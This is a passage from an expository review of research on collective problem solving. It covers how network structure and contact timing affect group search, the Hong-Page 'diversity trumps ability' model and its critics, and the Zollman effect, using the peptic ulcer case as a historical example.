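The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 tries. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery. Seven of the partly connected groups found both third ingredients, and all seven went on to combine them. In three of the other five, all the pairs had happened to take the same path. In the remaining two, the pairs had taken different paths, but the whole group moved to one of them after the visits, so contact destroyed useful variety.

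Derex and Boyd designed the task so that high scores required both paths. The experiment shows how copying affects inventions that combine separate lines of work, but not how common such inventions are. Derex and Boyd also warn that very small, isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills they already have. Consistent with this warning, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) presents a model in which an intermediate degree of separation works best.

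A task closer to research gave a similar result. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models. Each competition compared a team in an efficient network with a team in an inefficient one, and the teams in inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a new solution only if it improved on their own, so they behaved much more like Lazer and Friedman's agents than people normally do.

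Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer varied the timing of contact instead of the network in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018). Groups of three people looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some groups saw each other's routes after every round, some only at intervals, and some never. Groups in constant contact found better routes on average than groups without contact, but they found the best route less often. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as groups without contact, and their average was about as good as under constant contact. Their routes improved most when they saw each other's work again after a break. In Wu's simulations, too, a pause between rounds of copying gave agents time to finish exploring one idea before they saw a better one.

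### Why the experiments disagree

What people copy may be part of the answer. Barkoczi and Galesic note that Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours had chosen. This resembles the conformist rule, under which efficient networks also do better in simulations.

The shape of the networks could then explain the result. Suppose a player's three neighbours are also neighbours of each other. When one of them finds a good spot and the other two join him, she sees three people in the same place and is likely to follow. If her neighbours have no contact with each other, she probably sees only one person there and keeps looking. Networks with long distances tend to have more neighbours who are connected to each other, so people in them may have more chances to conform. Consistent with this, Mason and Watts found that players in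 the efficient networks, where distances are short, explored more. The explanation is still an interpretation of their data, as Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they do not know exactly which strategies the players used.

Other experiments confirm that people do more than copy the best solution. Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2013), in *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group*, found that participants considered how well a solution scored, how popular its parts were and how similar it was to their own. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts themselves pointed out that people copied partially and inexactly. Someone who copies inexactly tries a nearby spot on the map, so even imitation can turn up a new solution.

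Derex and Boyd offer another explanation, that the tasks differed in whether early choices closed off later ones. A player stuck on a low peak in Mason and Watts's game could try any other point on the map in the next round, risking a poor score only in that round. A player who had reached the third ingredient on path A could not jump to the third one on path B. She had to start path B from the beginning, making remedies that scored well below her current one. Lazer and Friedman's agents were limited in the same way as the students, since they could change only one decision at a time and could reach a distant part of the landscape only by copying an agent already there.

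The two explanations are compatible, but Barkoczi and Galesic have some evidence that the landscape is not the only cause. When they repeated their simulations on Mason and Watts's type of landscape, which network did better still depended on the copying rule. An experiment that gave people both tasks, and limited what they could copy in each, would separate the two effects better.

Real researchers also exchange more than finished solutions. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer found that dense clustering in 16-person networks led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. In a simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents could either copy a solution or combine their different skills to find a new one. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, while highly connected ones did better when agents mostly collaborated. Agents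 in a highly connected network could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

### Transient diversity as the common factor

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many of these mechanisms work in the same way, by keeping a wider range of solutions in use while the group moves towards agreement. This can happen when people are slow to change their habits, messages between them contain errors, or the network is sparse. A group can also widen the range of solutions it searches. March's slow learners, Wu's random copying and Derex and Boyd's separated pairs all fit this description, and all needed more time.

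More variety is not always better. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, agents who never copied anyone kept exploring but ended with worse solutions than conformists who sampled only a few others, because the non-copiers' good solutions did not spread. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) found a similar limit in a bandit problem, where agents share evidence instead of copying solutions. In communities of 12 or more, the largest share of agents had identified the better option after 2,000 rounds when about 35 per cent of possible links were present. With fewer links, differences between agents lasted too long and knowledge of the better option did not reach everyone.

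Mason and Watts's experiment is the difficult case for the principle, because faster communication went with better results. Smaldino and colleagues allow for exceptions when a problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error. Mason and Watts's map, on which players could try any point, is closer to such a problem than a path of inventions is, but the efficient networks also did better on the complex landscapes, where good spots were rare.

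A better defence of the principle that diversity helps is that the efficient networks may have preserved more variety. Their greater exploration suggests this, and the slower networks would have lost variety if people copied mainly when their neighbours agreed. Mason and Watts's result would then count against the idea that a slower network always protects diversity, but leave open whether diversity helps. However, anyone can defend the principle this way if they look for variety only after learning which groups succeeded. A proper test would count the different solutions in each group during the early rounds and check whether that number predicts the quality of the group's final solution.

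## Teams with different problem-solving methods

In Lazer and Friedman's model, every agent improves its solution in the same way, by changing one decision at a time. If one agent gets stuck at a local peak, any other agent would get stuck there too, so the group benefits only from its members' different starting points. Real researchers also differ in the changes they know how to make. A statistician may see how to improve a drug trial that a chemist thinks can't be improved.

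Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated teams whose members used different problem-solving methods. Teams picked at random did better than teams of the best individual problem solvers, a result Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The phrase spread far beyond modelling, and according to Grim and colleagues, supporters of diversity in the armed forces cited the result in a brief to the US Supreme Court. The simulation is easy to reproduce, but the accompanying theorem is much weaker than its popular name suggests.

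### A relay around a ring

The problem in the simulation is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has a heuristic, a fixed rule for finding a better solution, which consists of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) first looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. From its current point, it then looks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent's ability is the average value of the points where it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

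The agents in a team search in relay. The first searches until it gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find an improvement. A team can therefore get stuck only where every member would be stuck.

A ring of ten points is enough to show how this helps:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
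| Value | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 8 | 40 | 12 | 50 | 30 | 7 |

Suppose agent A can take only steps of 2 and agent B only steps of 3. From point 0, A moves to point 2, worth 20, and stops because point 4 is worth only 8. B moves from point 0 to point 3, worth 15, and stops because point 6 is worth only 12. If they take turns, A moves the team to point 2, B moves it to point 5, worth 40, and A then moves it to point 7, worth 50, the maximum. Two copies of A would stay at point 2, because the second copy can check only points that the first has already checked.

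Over all ten starting points, A averages 33.7 and B averages 34.2, while the relay averages 44 if A goes first. The relay sometimes falls short of 50 because both agents get stuck at point 8, which is worth 30.

### The ten best against ten at random

Hong and Page introduced their question with an example about hiring. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60 and 90 per cent. It can hire twenty of the highest scorers or twenty people at random. To compare the two policies in their model, Hong and Page ranked all the possible agents by ability, and formed one team from the top of the list and another by random choice. They repeated this 50 times for each setting and obtained these average scores:

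| Team size | Possible step sizes | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The difference is small but consistent. When Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 different rings, the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time.

The best agents do worse as a team because they resemble each other. If steps of 4 and 12 happen to lead from low points to high ones on a particular ring, most of the top agents will use those steps. Grim and colleagues list the nine best agents on each of ten rings. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and the group had only five different step sizes in total. On the other rings, the top nine had four to seven. Nine random agents would have about eleven of the twelve possible step sizes.

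Every extra step size makes it harder for a team to get stuck. The largest of n random numbers between 0 and 100 is 100n/(n + 1) on average. A point higher than three others is the largest of four, so its expected value is 80, while the expected value of a point higher than twelve others is about 93. The agents' actual scores follow the same pattern but are somewhat higher, because more starting points lead to the higher stopping points.

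Choosing agents at random also lowered the team's average ability only slightly. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6. An organisation whose applicants scored between 60 and 90 would lose far more ability by hiring at random.

### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. (A separate theorem of theirs, about averaged estimates, concerns the pooling of judgements and not search.) It applies to a finite set of solutions, of which one, x*, has the highest value. V(x) is the value of solution x, and φ(x) is the solution that problem solver φ ends up with after starting from x. Hong and Page make four assumptions:

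- **Improvement.** V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Searching never makes a solution worse, and a problem solver who searches again from where it stopped gets no further.
- **Difficulty.** For every problem solver, there is at least one starting point from which it fails to reach x*.
- **Diversity.** For every solution x other than x*, there is at least one problem solver for whom φ(x) ≠ x, so somebody can always move on.
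- **Uniqueness.** One problem solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem assumes that problem solvers are drawn at random from a set. Each one has some chance of being picked on every draw, and the same one can be picked more than once. With probability 1, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger number N, such that a team of N₁ problem solvers drawn at random does better than a team of the N₁ individually best out of N drawn in the same way.

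Adding a third agent makes the ten-point ring satisfy all these assumptions. Agent C takes steps of 9, which on a ring of ten points means moving back one point. It can move from point 8 to point 7, so there is now no point below the maximum where all the agents get stuck. C is the weakest of the three, with an average of 31, and B is the strongest. A team containing A, B and C always reaches 50, while a team of copies of B averages 34.2, however many copies it has.

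The proof depends mainly on the diversity assumption, which ensures that the full set of problem solvers always finds the best solution. The difficulty assumption implies that the best individual sometimes fails to find it, and the improvement assumption implies that extra copies of that individual do not help. The full set must therefore beat any number of copies of its best member. The rest of the proof shows only that random draws will produce these two teams.

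The mathematician Abigail Thompson made this objection in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), using a die whose six faces stand for six problem solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so a random team of fifty will contain all six problem solvers. In 10,000 throws the best problem solver will come up about 1,667 times, so the "fifty best" will be fifty copies of the same one. The theorem compares these two teams, and Thompson concluded that it does little more than restate its hypotheses. It also does not apply to hiring, because an employer cannot choose fifty people from a pool of six and instead has to choose a few from a large pool of different applicants.

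The assumptions cannot all hold when a question has only two possible answers. The diversity assumption would require a problem solver who moves from the wrong answer to the right one. That problem solver would never fail, which the difficulty assumption rules out. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* therefore proposes a different model for small groups that face yes-or-no questions.

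### Counterexamples

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. Suppose two solutions have the same value. One agent moves from the first to the second, another moves back, and no agent can get from either to anything better. The diversity assumption holds because some agent can always move, but the team never makes progress. Requiring every solution to have a different value solves this problem.

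Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, showed that the theorem also fails without some of its other assumptions. One of his counterexamples has two agents who tie for best. With suitable numbers, it looks like this:

| Starting solution | Value | Where agent 1 stops | Where agent 2 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | a | c |
| b | 0.4 | b | c |
| c | 0.5 | d | c |
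| d | 1 | d | d |

Both agents average 0.625. Agent 2 can take the team from a or b to c, and agent 1 can then take it from c to d. The two best individuals therefore always find the best solution together, so no other team can beat them. Hong and Page had said that uniqueness holds in all but exceptional cases, and an exact tie would be a coincidence. But Romaniega points out that real measurements of ability are uncertain, so several people may be equally good candidates for the top position.

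He also questions the assumption that copies of a good problem solver are useless. Two equally skilled people could divide the work, or one could continue when the other ran out of time. If so, a large enough team of copies might do as well as any other team. The theorem can also fail if a team cannot include the same problem solver twice. The three best agents on the ten-point ring would then be A, B and C, and no random team could do better.

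These counterexamples show that the theorem does not answer Hong and Page's question about hiring. In effect, it compares one excellent person with a group that almost certainly includes that person and everyone else the group needs. Its "best" team has no variety because of how the members are drawn, so the theorem cannot show that real experts are alike.

Romaniega then proved an opposing theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. Members of his able team never make a solution worse. His diverse team has more variety but slightly less ability, and its members can counter each other's proposals until they reach deadlock. He uses the theorem to show that small changes to the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, and does not claim that it describes society any better than the original.

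### What defenders of the result can claim

According to Grim and colleagues, Page had already dealt with the objection about tied values in a 2007 book, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other objections do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Hong and Page had themselves acknowledged that the "best" agents were identical because of the simplified, finite version of their theorem. They wrote that in a more general version, the best agents are similar but need not be identical. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), Barrett argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

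In comments on the result, Mayo-Wilson defends the more limited claim that Hong and Page showed it is not true by definition that the best team always consists of the best individuals. Many people draw this generalization from cases like relay teams, where a coach will pick the fastest runners. Hong and Page gave a consistent model of problem solving in which the generalization fails, and one such example, even an artificial one, is enough to show that it is not true by definition.

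But this defence does not support the practical advice that made the result famous. Thompson quotes a passage from Page's 2007 book about an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants. Page wrote that, provided all the applicants are smart, the employer should keep the theorem in mind and seek out difference. Only the simulation, not the theorem, compares teams chosen even roughly this way.

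The theorem also can't explain why the simulation came out as it did, because the simulation breaks the diversity assumption. On a ring of 2,000 points, agents that can take steps of up to 20 can move on from the second-highest point only if the highest is among the next 20, which has a chance of about 1 per cent. So on almost every ring, any agent that reached the second-highest point would get stuck there. Random teams still win in the simulation, but they don't always find the maximum.

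### Randomness or diversity?

Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can make an algorithm much more effective. Thompson therefore suspected that the random teams did well because they were random, and that their diversity had nothing to do with it.

Thompson tested this with Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares two heuristics position by position. She reasoned that if diversity were responsible, the most diverse teams should beat random ones. She built several teams of ten with the highest possible diversity score, and each did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

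However, the measure is a poor guide to which points a team can reach. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both agents use the same three step sizes in a different order. With twenty possible step sizes, a team of ten can get the highest diversity score while using only ten of them, whereas ten random agents would use about sixteen.

Grim and colleagues instead built teams that had as many different step sizes as possible. These teams did significantly better than random ones. Grim and colleagues report that Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) similarly showed that teams that are diverse by some measures are clearly stronger than random teams. This is a good answer to Thompson's explanation. Random selection helps because it usually produces a team with many different step sizes, and deliberately choosing such a team works even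 better.

Thompson also objected to the word "diversity". The measure counts disagreements between lists of numbers, so one could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that employers should hire people who dislike each other. The number of different step sizes is less open to this objection because it has a clear role in the search, since a team with more step sizes has fewer places to get stuck. No simulation can settle whether people's methods resemble step sizes on a ring.

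### Luck and expertise

The best agents on a random ring are mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues compared the top agents on 100 random rings and found that every step size was about equally common among them. An agent that did well on one ring had no particular advantage on the next. They argue that such agents should not be called experts, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. For example, someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should be able to judge next year's too. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018), make a related criticism of political theorists who use the result to argue for democracy over rule by experts.

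Skill does carry over between the smoothed rings, which Grim and colleagues made by assigning random heights only to some of the points and joining them with straight slopes. They called the average distance between those points the smoothing factor. When it was 4, 99.6 per cent of the top agents used steps of 1 and 96.4 per cent used steps of 12. A step of 1 lets an agent climb a slope without overshooting the top, and a step of 12 gives it the best chance of crossing a valley.

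Teams of the best agents also began to win at about this point. With a smoothing factor of 6, they averaged 76.0 and random teams averaged 75.6. This difference was tiny, but the best agents had a clear advantage on smoother rings. Both kinds of team scored much lower than on random rings, probably because smoothing also creates wider valleys, which are harder to cross.

Diversity can help even when some agents have real expertise. Random teams regained the lead on smooth rings when agents had more step sizes to draw on. As a rough rule, they did better when the largest possible step was at least three times the smoothing factor, such as 24 for a smoothing factor of 8. With a larger range of steps, a team of similar agents can miss more of them.

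The way a team worked together also affected how well it did. Grim and colleagues replaced the relay with a tournament, in which all the agents search from the same point at once and the team then moves to the best point anyone has found. The tournament greatly helped random teams, even on many of the smoother rings where the best agents had won the relay. Hong and Page, who tested only random rings, had reported that their results did not seem to depend on the procedure.

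Team size affects the random team's advantage in two opposite ways. In a very small team, random agents may not have enough different steps to make up for their lower ability. Grim and colleagues found that the best agents had their greatest advantage in teams of three, and that random agents did relatively better in teams of six and nine. But in Hong and Page's simulations, the random team's lead shrank from about 2 points to 1 when the team grew from ten to twenty, because the twenty best agents were more varied than the ten best. The random team's advantage should therefore be greatest at some intermediate size.

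In many of the settings that Grim and colleagues tested, teams that combined some of the best agents with some randomly chosen ones did better than teams made up only of the best agents or only of randomly chosen ones.

### When ability makes a real difference

Even on a smooth ring, an agent's ability is limited because each agent has exactly three step sizes. An agent with all twelve would get stuck only where every possible team gets stuck, so it could do about as well alone as a varied team. Thompson goes further, pointing out that the most able problem solver would check every point on the ring. The simulation excludes such agents, so it compares teams whose members all know the same number of methods, whereas in real research an expert may well know more methods than a beginner.

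In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed Hong and Page's ring model and another of their models, in which solutions are strings of binary digits. They concluded that neither was suitable for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but argue that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. In 2021, they had proposed a different version of the problem, designed to give ability a more meaningful role.

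Their criticism damages the original result more than the discovery that it depends on smoothness does. Grim and colleagues identified conditions under which one team or the other wins, but they used agents with the same narrow limits. Under those limits, we can learn little about real teams from the exact point at which the advantage shifts from one team to the other, and a smoothing factor of 4 has no obvious equivalent in a laboratory.

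The models also leave out most of the difficulties of working together. In the relay, every agent understands the previous agent's solution perfectly and agrees about its value. Hong and Page acknowledged that people who think about a problem differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions, and suggested that a firm might prefer people who describe the problem in the same way but use different methods to solve it. They also noted that socially diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust. The simulated agents have no social identities. Grim and colleagues conclude that the original simulation is no better evidence that more women in science would lead to more discoveries than their own results on smoother rings are evidence of the opposite.

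### Where similar experts get stuck

These criticisms do not refute the idea that people with similar methods tend to get stuck in the same places. A second expert who would get stuck where the first one did adds nothing to the search, however good both of them are. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) explains that experts may be similar because the most effective search methods resemble each other on most landscapes, so a group selected for success will tend to share them. A random group is likely to be more varied if the landscape is rugged enough and there are many possible methods.

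How much this matters depends on the problem. In *Diversity isn't just about justice*, an interview with Henry Farrell, Page accepts that individual ability may be all that counts in simple routine work. If one person can cut down ten trees in an hour and another can cut down eight, together they can cut down eighteen, whether or not they use the same technique. Variety is most valuable when one person's partial solution gives somebody else a new place to start, as A's did for B on the ten-point ring.

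An organisation could look for this situation by checking which problems its applicants fail to solve, as well as how many. Choosing the highest scorers will already produce a varied team if they all fail on different problems. But if they all fail on the same ones, a weaker applicant who can solve those problems may be more useful than another high scorer. On the ten-point ring, for example, C had the lowest average of the three agents but was the only one that could move on from point 8.

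## How shared evidence can end research on the better theory

Unlike Hong and Page's agents, who can read the exact value of any solution they try, researchers in a bandit problem can only estimate how good an option is, and a run of bad luck may mislead them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) described a situation in which scientists who share all their results are more likely to settle on the worse of two theories than scientists who share them with only a few colleagues. This can happen even though sharing results gives everyone a larger sample, which ought to protect a community from bad luck.

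The scientists in this model reason correctly from the evidence they have, and they don't copy one another. They settle on the worse theory because they stop testing the better one, like the doctor who gives up the better treatment after a few failures.

### One round of testing

Zollman took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It is a bandit problem with two options, which could be an old drug and a new one:

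- Theory A succeeds half of the time, and everyone knows this.
- Theory B succeeds slightly more often. The agents know only that its rate is either a certain distance above A's or the same distance below it.
- Each agent starts with a random credence that B is the better theory. In every round, she tests B if her credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
- She runs a fixed number of trials. She then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to her own results and those of her neighbours in a network.

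The agents learn nothing from testing A, since they already know its success rate. If every agent's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, nobody tests B again and the community stays with A permanently. A run ends when this happens, or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

Suppose B's true rate is 0.6, and the agents think it is either 0.6 or 0.4. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. A success is 1.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.6 as at 0.4, so each success multiplies the odds for B by 1.5. Each failure divides them by 1.5. An agent who sees four successes and six failures therefore divides her odds by 1.5 twice, or by 2.25 in all. If her credence was 0.6, her odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.67 and her credence falls to 0.4, so she stops testing B. With a true rate of 0.6, about one in six batches of ten trials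 will contain four successes or fewer.

If everyone hears this result and has no other evidence about B, all those with a credence below about 0.69, which corresponds to odds of 2.25, will also stop testing B. The next table follows six agents who sit in a circle in the order shown, four of whom test B. The first of these four has four successes in ten. The other three each have five in ten, which leaves the odds unchanged because the successes and failures cancel.

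| Agent | Credence at the start | Successes with B | Credence if everyone shares results | Credence if only neighbours share results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 5 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 5 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 5 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.30 | Tests A | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.45 | Tests A | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When everyone shares results, research on the better theory ends after a single round if the 40 trials produce 19 successes or fewer, which has about a 7 per cent chance of happening. When only neighbours share results, agents 3 and 4 do not hear about agent 1's bad luck and keep testing B. If each of them then has six successes in ten, which is B's normal rate, their credences rise above 0.9. Agent 2 hears agent 3's result, so her credence returns to 0.55 and she starts testing B again. Her results will then reach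 agent 1.

Agents who hear from fewer colleagues have smaller samples, so each is more likely to be wrong about B at any given moment. But they are less likely to all be wrong at the same time, and B survives as long as one of them is still testing it.

### Speed against reliability

Zollman compared three kinds of network, with three to ten agents each. In a cycle, each agent sees only the results of the two agents beside her. A wheel adds a central agent to the cycle, who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, every agent sees everyone's results. The cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least. Zollman also tested every network that six agents can form, and again found that communities with more links learned faster but chose the better theory less often. Researchers now call this greater reliability of sparse networks the Zollman effect.

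Zollman set B's true success rate at 0.501 and gave each agent 1,000 trials per round. With ten agents, those in the complete network settle on B in about 89 per cent of runs, and those in the cycle in about 97 per cent. The problem is hard because about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 trials will contain more failures than successes. Each batch changes the agents' credences only a little, but several misleading batches in a row can push every agent's credence below 0.5.

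Lazer and Friedman found a similar trade-off among agents who copied solutions, but Bala and Goyal's agents share only evidence. Unlike people in an information cascade, who see only what others have chosen, these agents already see their neighbours' full results, so more openness about evidence would not help them.

The harm depends on agents' beliefs affecting what they learn next. If results about B kept arriving whatever anyone was testing, later results would correct the early ones, and agents could only gain from seeing more of them. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman treats this effect of belief on learning as the distinguishing feature of search problems, where people have to look for information.

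The agents must also be unwilling to test a theory they think is worse, even to learn something. This is plausible where scientists need early successes to win jobs and grants. It would also happen if each scientist left the less promising theory to someone else.

In 2010, Zollman published a more general version in which the agents know neither theory's success rate and can consider any value between 0 and 1. The sparse networks again did better. In this version, a researcher can miss the better theory without any bad luck. Suppose she expects one method to work 25 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent. She is right about the second, but the first would work 80 per cent of the time. She uses the second, gets the results she expected and never has a reason to try the first. A colleague who started with a different opinion could correct her if he had not already given up the first method.

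### What happened to the bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. According to the usual account, for much of the twentieth century doctors had two main explanations for ulcers: too much stomach acid, or bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. Researchers gave up the bacterial theory and spent some thirty years on ways to control acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the major cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. Palmer's staining method does not reveal this kind of bacterium.

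The story resembles the bandit model. Each researcher had a good reason to believe a large and careful study. Once they were all working on acid, their own work produced little evidence about bacteria. Zollman concluded that Palmer's study had been too influential.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, doubted that much bacterial research was left for Palmer to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers published from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study. Of the 162 they could analyse, 145 used words containing "acid", while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those included bacteria among other factors.

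In a broader search of the database, Radomski and colleagues looked for articles that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria. They found 10 among the 2,579 articles on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and 13 among the 3,251 from 1954 to 1964, which is about 0.4 per cent both before and after Palmer's study. Most of the earlier 10 were not about the bacterial theory.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acid levels alone could cause ulcers, and from 1943 he promoted cutting the vagus nerve to reduce acid, an operation that seemed to work. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By about 1950 some researchers thought that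 ulcers had several causes acting together, so the choice was not simply between acid and bacteria.

The study covers only articles in one language and one database, and too few citation records survive from the period to show who relied on Palmer. It also starts in 1943, when the bacterial theory was already in decline. Earlier shared failures, such as the unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the first bacterial findings, could still have driven researchers away from the theory. But nobody has shown that they did, and the claim about Palmer's influence looks weak.

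Even the traditional account fits the model poorly. Bala and Goyal's agents are misled by chance results, which further trials tend to correct, whereas Palmer was misled by his method. If he had used the same stain on samples from another thousand people, he would probably have missed the bacteria again, and so would other researchers who used it, whether or not they had heard of his work. Using different laboratory methods would have helped more than communicating less.

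Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a famous study with a visible flaw would end research on the better theory, because the more people read the study, the more likely one of them is to notice the flaw. In this case, a 1940 paper that Palmer cited had already warned about the staining method. When scientists do reject a good theory too early, they more often split into camps, and the dispute keeps research on both theories going.

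The ulcer case may be hard to replace. In a suitable example, a community must have pursued the better theory and then dropped it, and the main reason must have been that misleading results had spread widely. Radomski and colleagues consider the other famous cases of neglected theories, Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift, and find that neither meets the second condition. They conclude that the Zollman effect remains a possibility worth exploring, but that there is not yet historical evidence that it is a danger.

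### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman originally wrote that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever numbers he put into the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) tested this claim by comparing cycles with complete networks over a much wider range of values. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of agents from 4 to 100, and the number of trials in a batch from one to several thousand, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times.

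The advantage of the cycle disappeared quickly as B improved. The middle column of this table gives the chance that a batch of 1,000 trials will contain more failures than successes, which helps to explain why:

| B's true success rate | Chance that a batch is misleading | Cycle's advantage with ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | About 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | Less than 2 percentage points |
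| 0.525 | 5% | None |

When misleading batches are rare, a connected community hardly ever sees enough of them at once to give up B. In a 2016 draft of the same article, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reported that with six agents the advantage was about 2 percentage points at a rate of 0.51 and effectively zero from 0.53 upwards.

Smaller batches made the Zollman effect stronger. The agent described earlier thinks that B's rate is either 0.6 or 0.4. A batch of ten trials has about a 17 per cent chance of misleading her, but a batch of 100 has less than a 2 per cent chance. She needs roughly the same total amount of data to reach a firm opinion in either case. With a large batch, she keeps testing B until she has enough evidence to judge it. With small batches, she reconsiders her choice more often, and each time a short run of failures may persuade her to stop.

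Larger communities had less to gain from sparse networks, because each round produced so much evidence that it was rarely misleading. With B's rate at 0.501 and 100 agents, the complete network settled on B in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always settled on B but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point in reliability. Very small communities also had little to gain, according to the draft. In a cycle of four, each agent already sees the results of two of her three colleagues.

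Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting of Bala and Goyal's model in which the complete network was more reliable than the cycle. They allow that the cycle may always have some advantage, even in settings where it is too small for their simulations to detect. The Zollman effect is large enough to matter only when a small community collects small batches of data about two theories of nearly equal merit.

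If only the success rate matters, a mistake also does the least harm here. When B's rate is 0.501, a community that wrongly settles on A averages one fewer success per 1,000 trials. Lowering the chance of that mistake by 8 percentage points therefore adds an average of 8 successes per 100,000 trials. The benefit could be greater if later research builds on the chosen theory, since the better theory might lead to discoveries that the worse one would not.

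The ulcer case again fits the model badly. Antibiotics can cure most ulcers caused by bacteria, while drugs that reduce acid mainly keep them under control. If a success is a cured patient, the two theories had very different success rates, and a connected community should have had little trouble identifying the better one once it tried both. Zollman could reply that a success in the model stands for a productive piece of research, but nobody knows how often each theory led to productive research.

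### Whether a fragile result should guide advice

Philosophers had begun to draw lessons for real science from Zollman's work. Some wrote that full communication in a research community is less than ideal, or that scientists might do better to know less about their colleagues' opinions. Zollman had suggested that when accuracy matters most, we should prefer communities of more isolated individuals.

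In their draft, Rosenstock and colleagues argued that only robust results from such models, those that survive changes in the numbers and assumptions, should guide advice. To tell whether it could use the Zollman effect, a community would have to know how many people were going to work on the problem and how much data they could collect. It would also have to know how far apart the theories were, which is what it was trying to find out. Estimates would not be enough, because the models are so simple that nobody can say which real quantity corresponds to a number in the simulation.

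Other assumptions matter too. A complete network can do better than a cycle if agents sometimes test the theory they think is worse, or if some agents are biased and never change their minds. Advising scientists to communicate less could therefore do harm if their community differs from Zollman's model in a way they have not noticed.

The draft listed three findings that passed the test. Communities need some transient diversity to avoid rejecting a good theory too soon. The shape of the network matters less when the problem is easy. And there is always a better remedy than cutting links, such as recruiting more researchers or running larger studies. If neither is possible, data must be scarce, and a community with scarce data has the most to lose by ignoring any of it. It would do better to keep everyone informed and make sure some people continue to test both theories.

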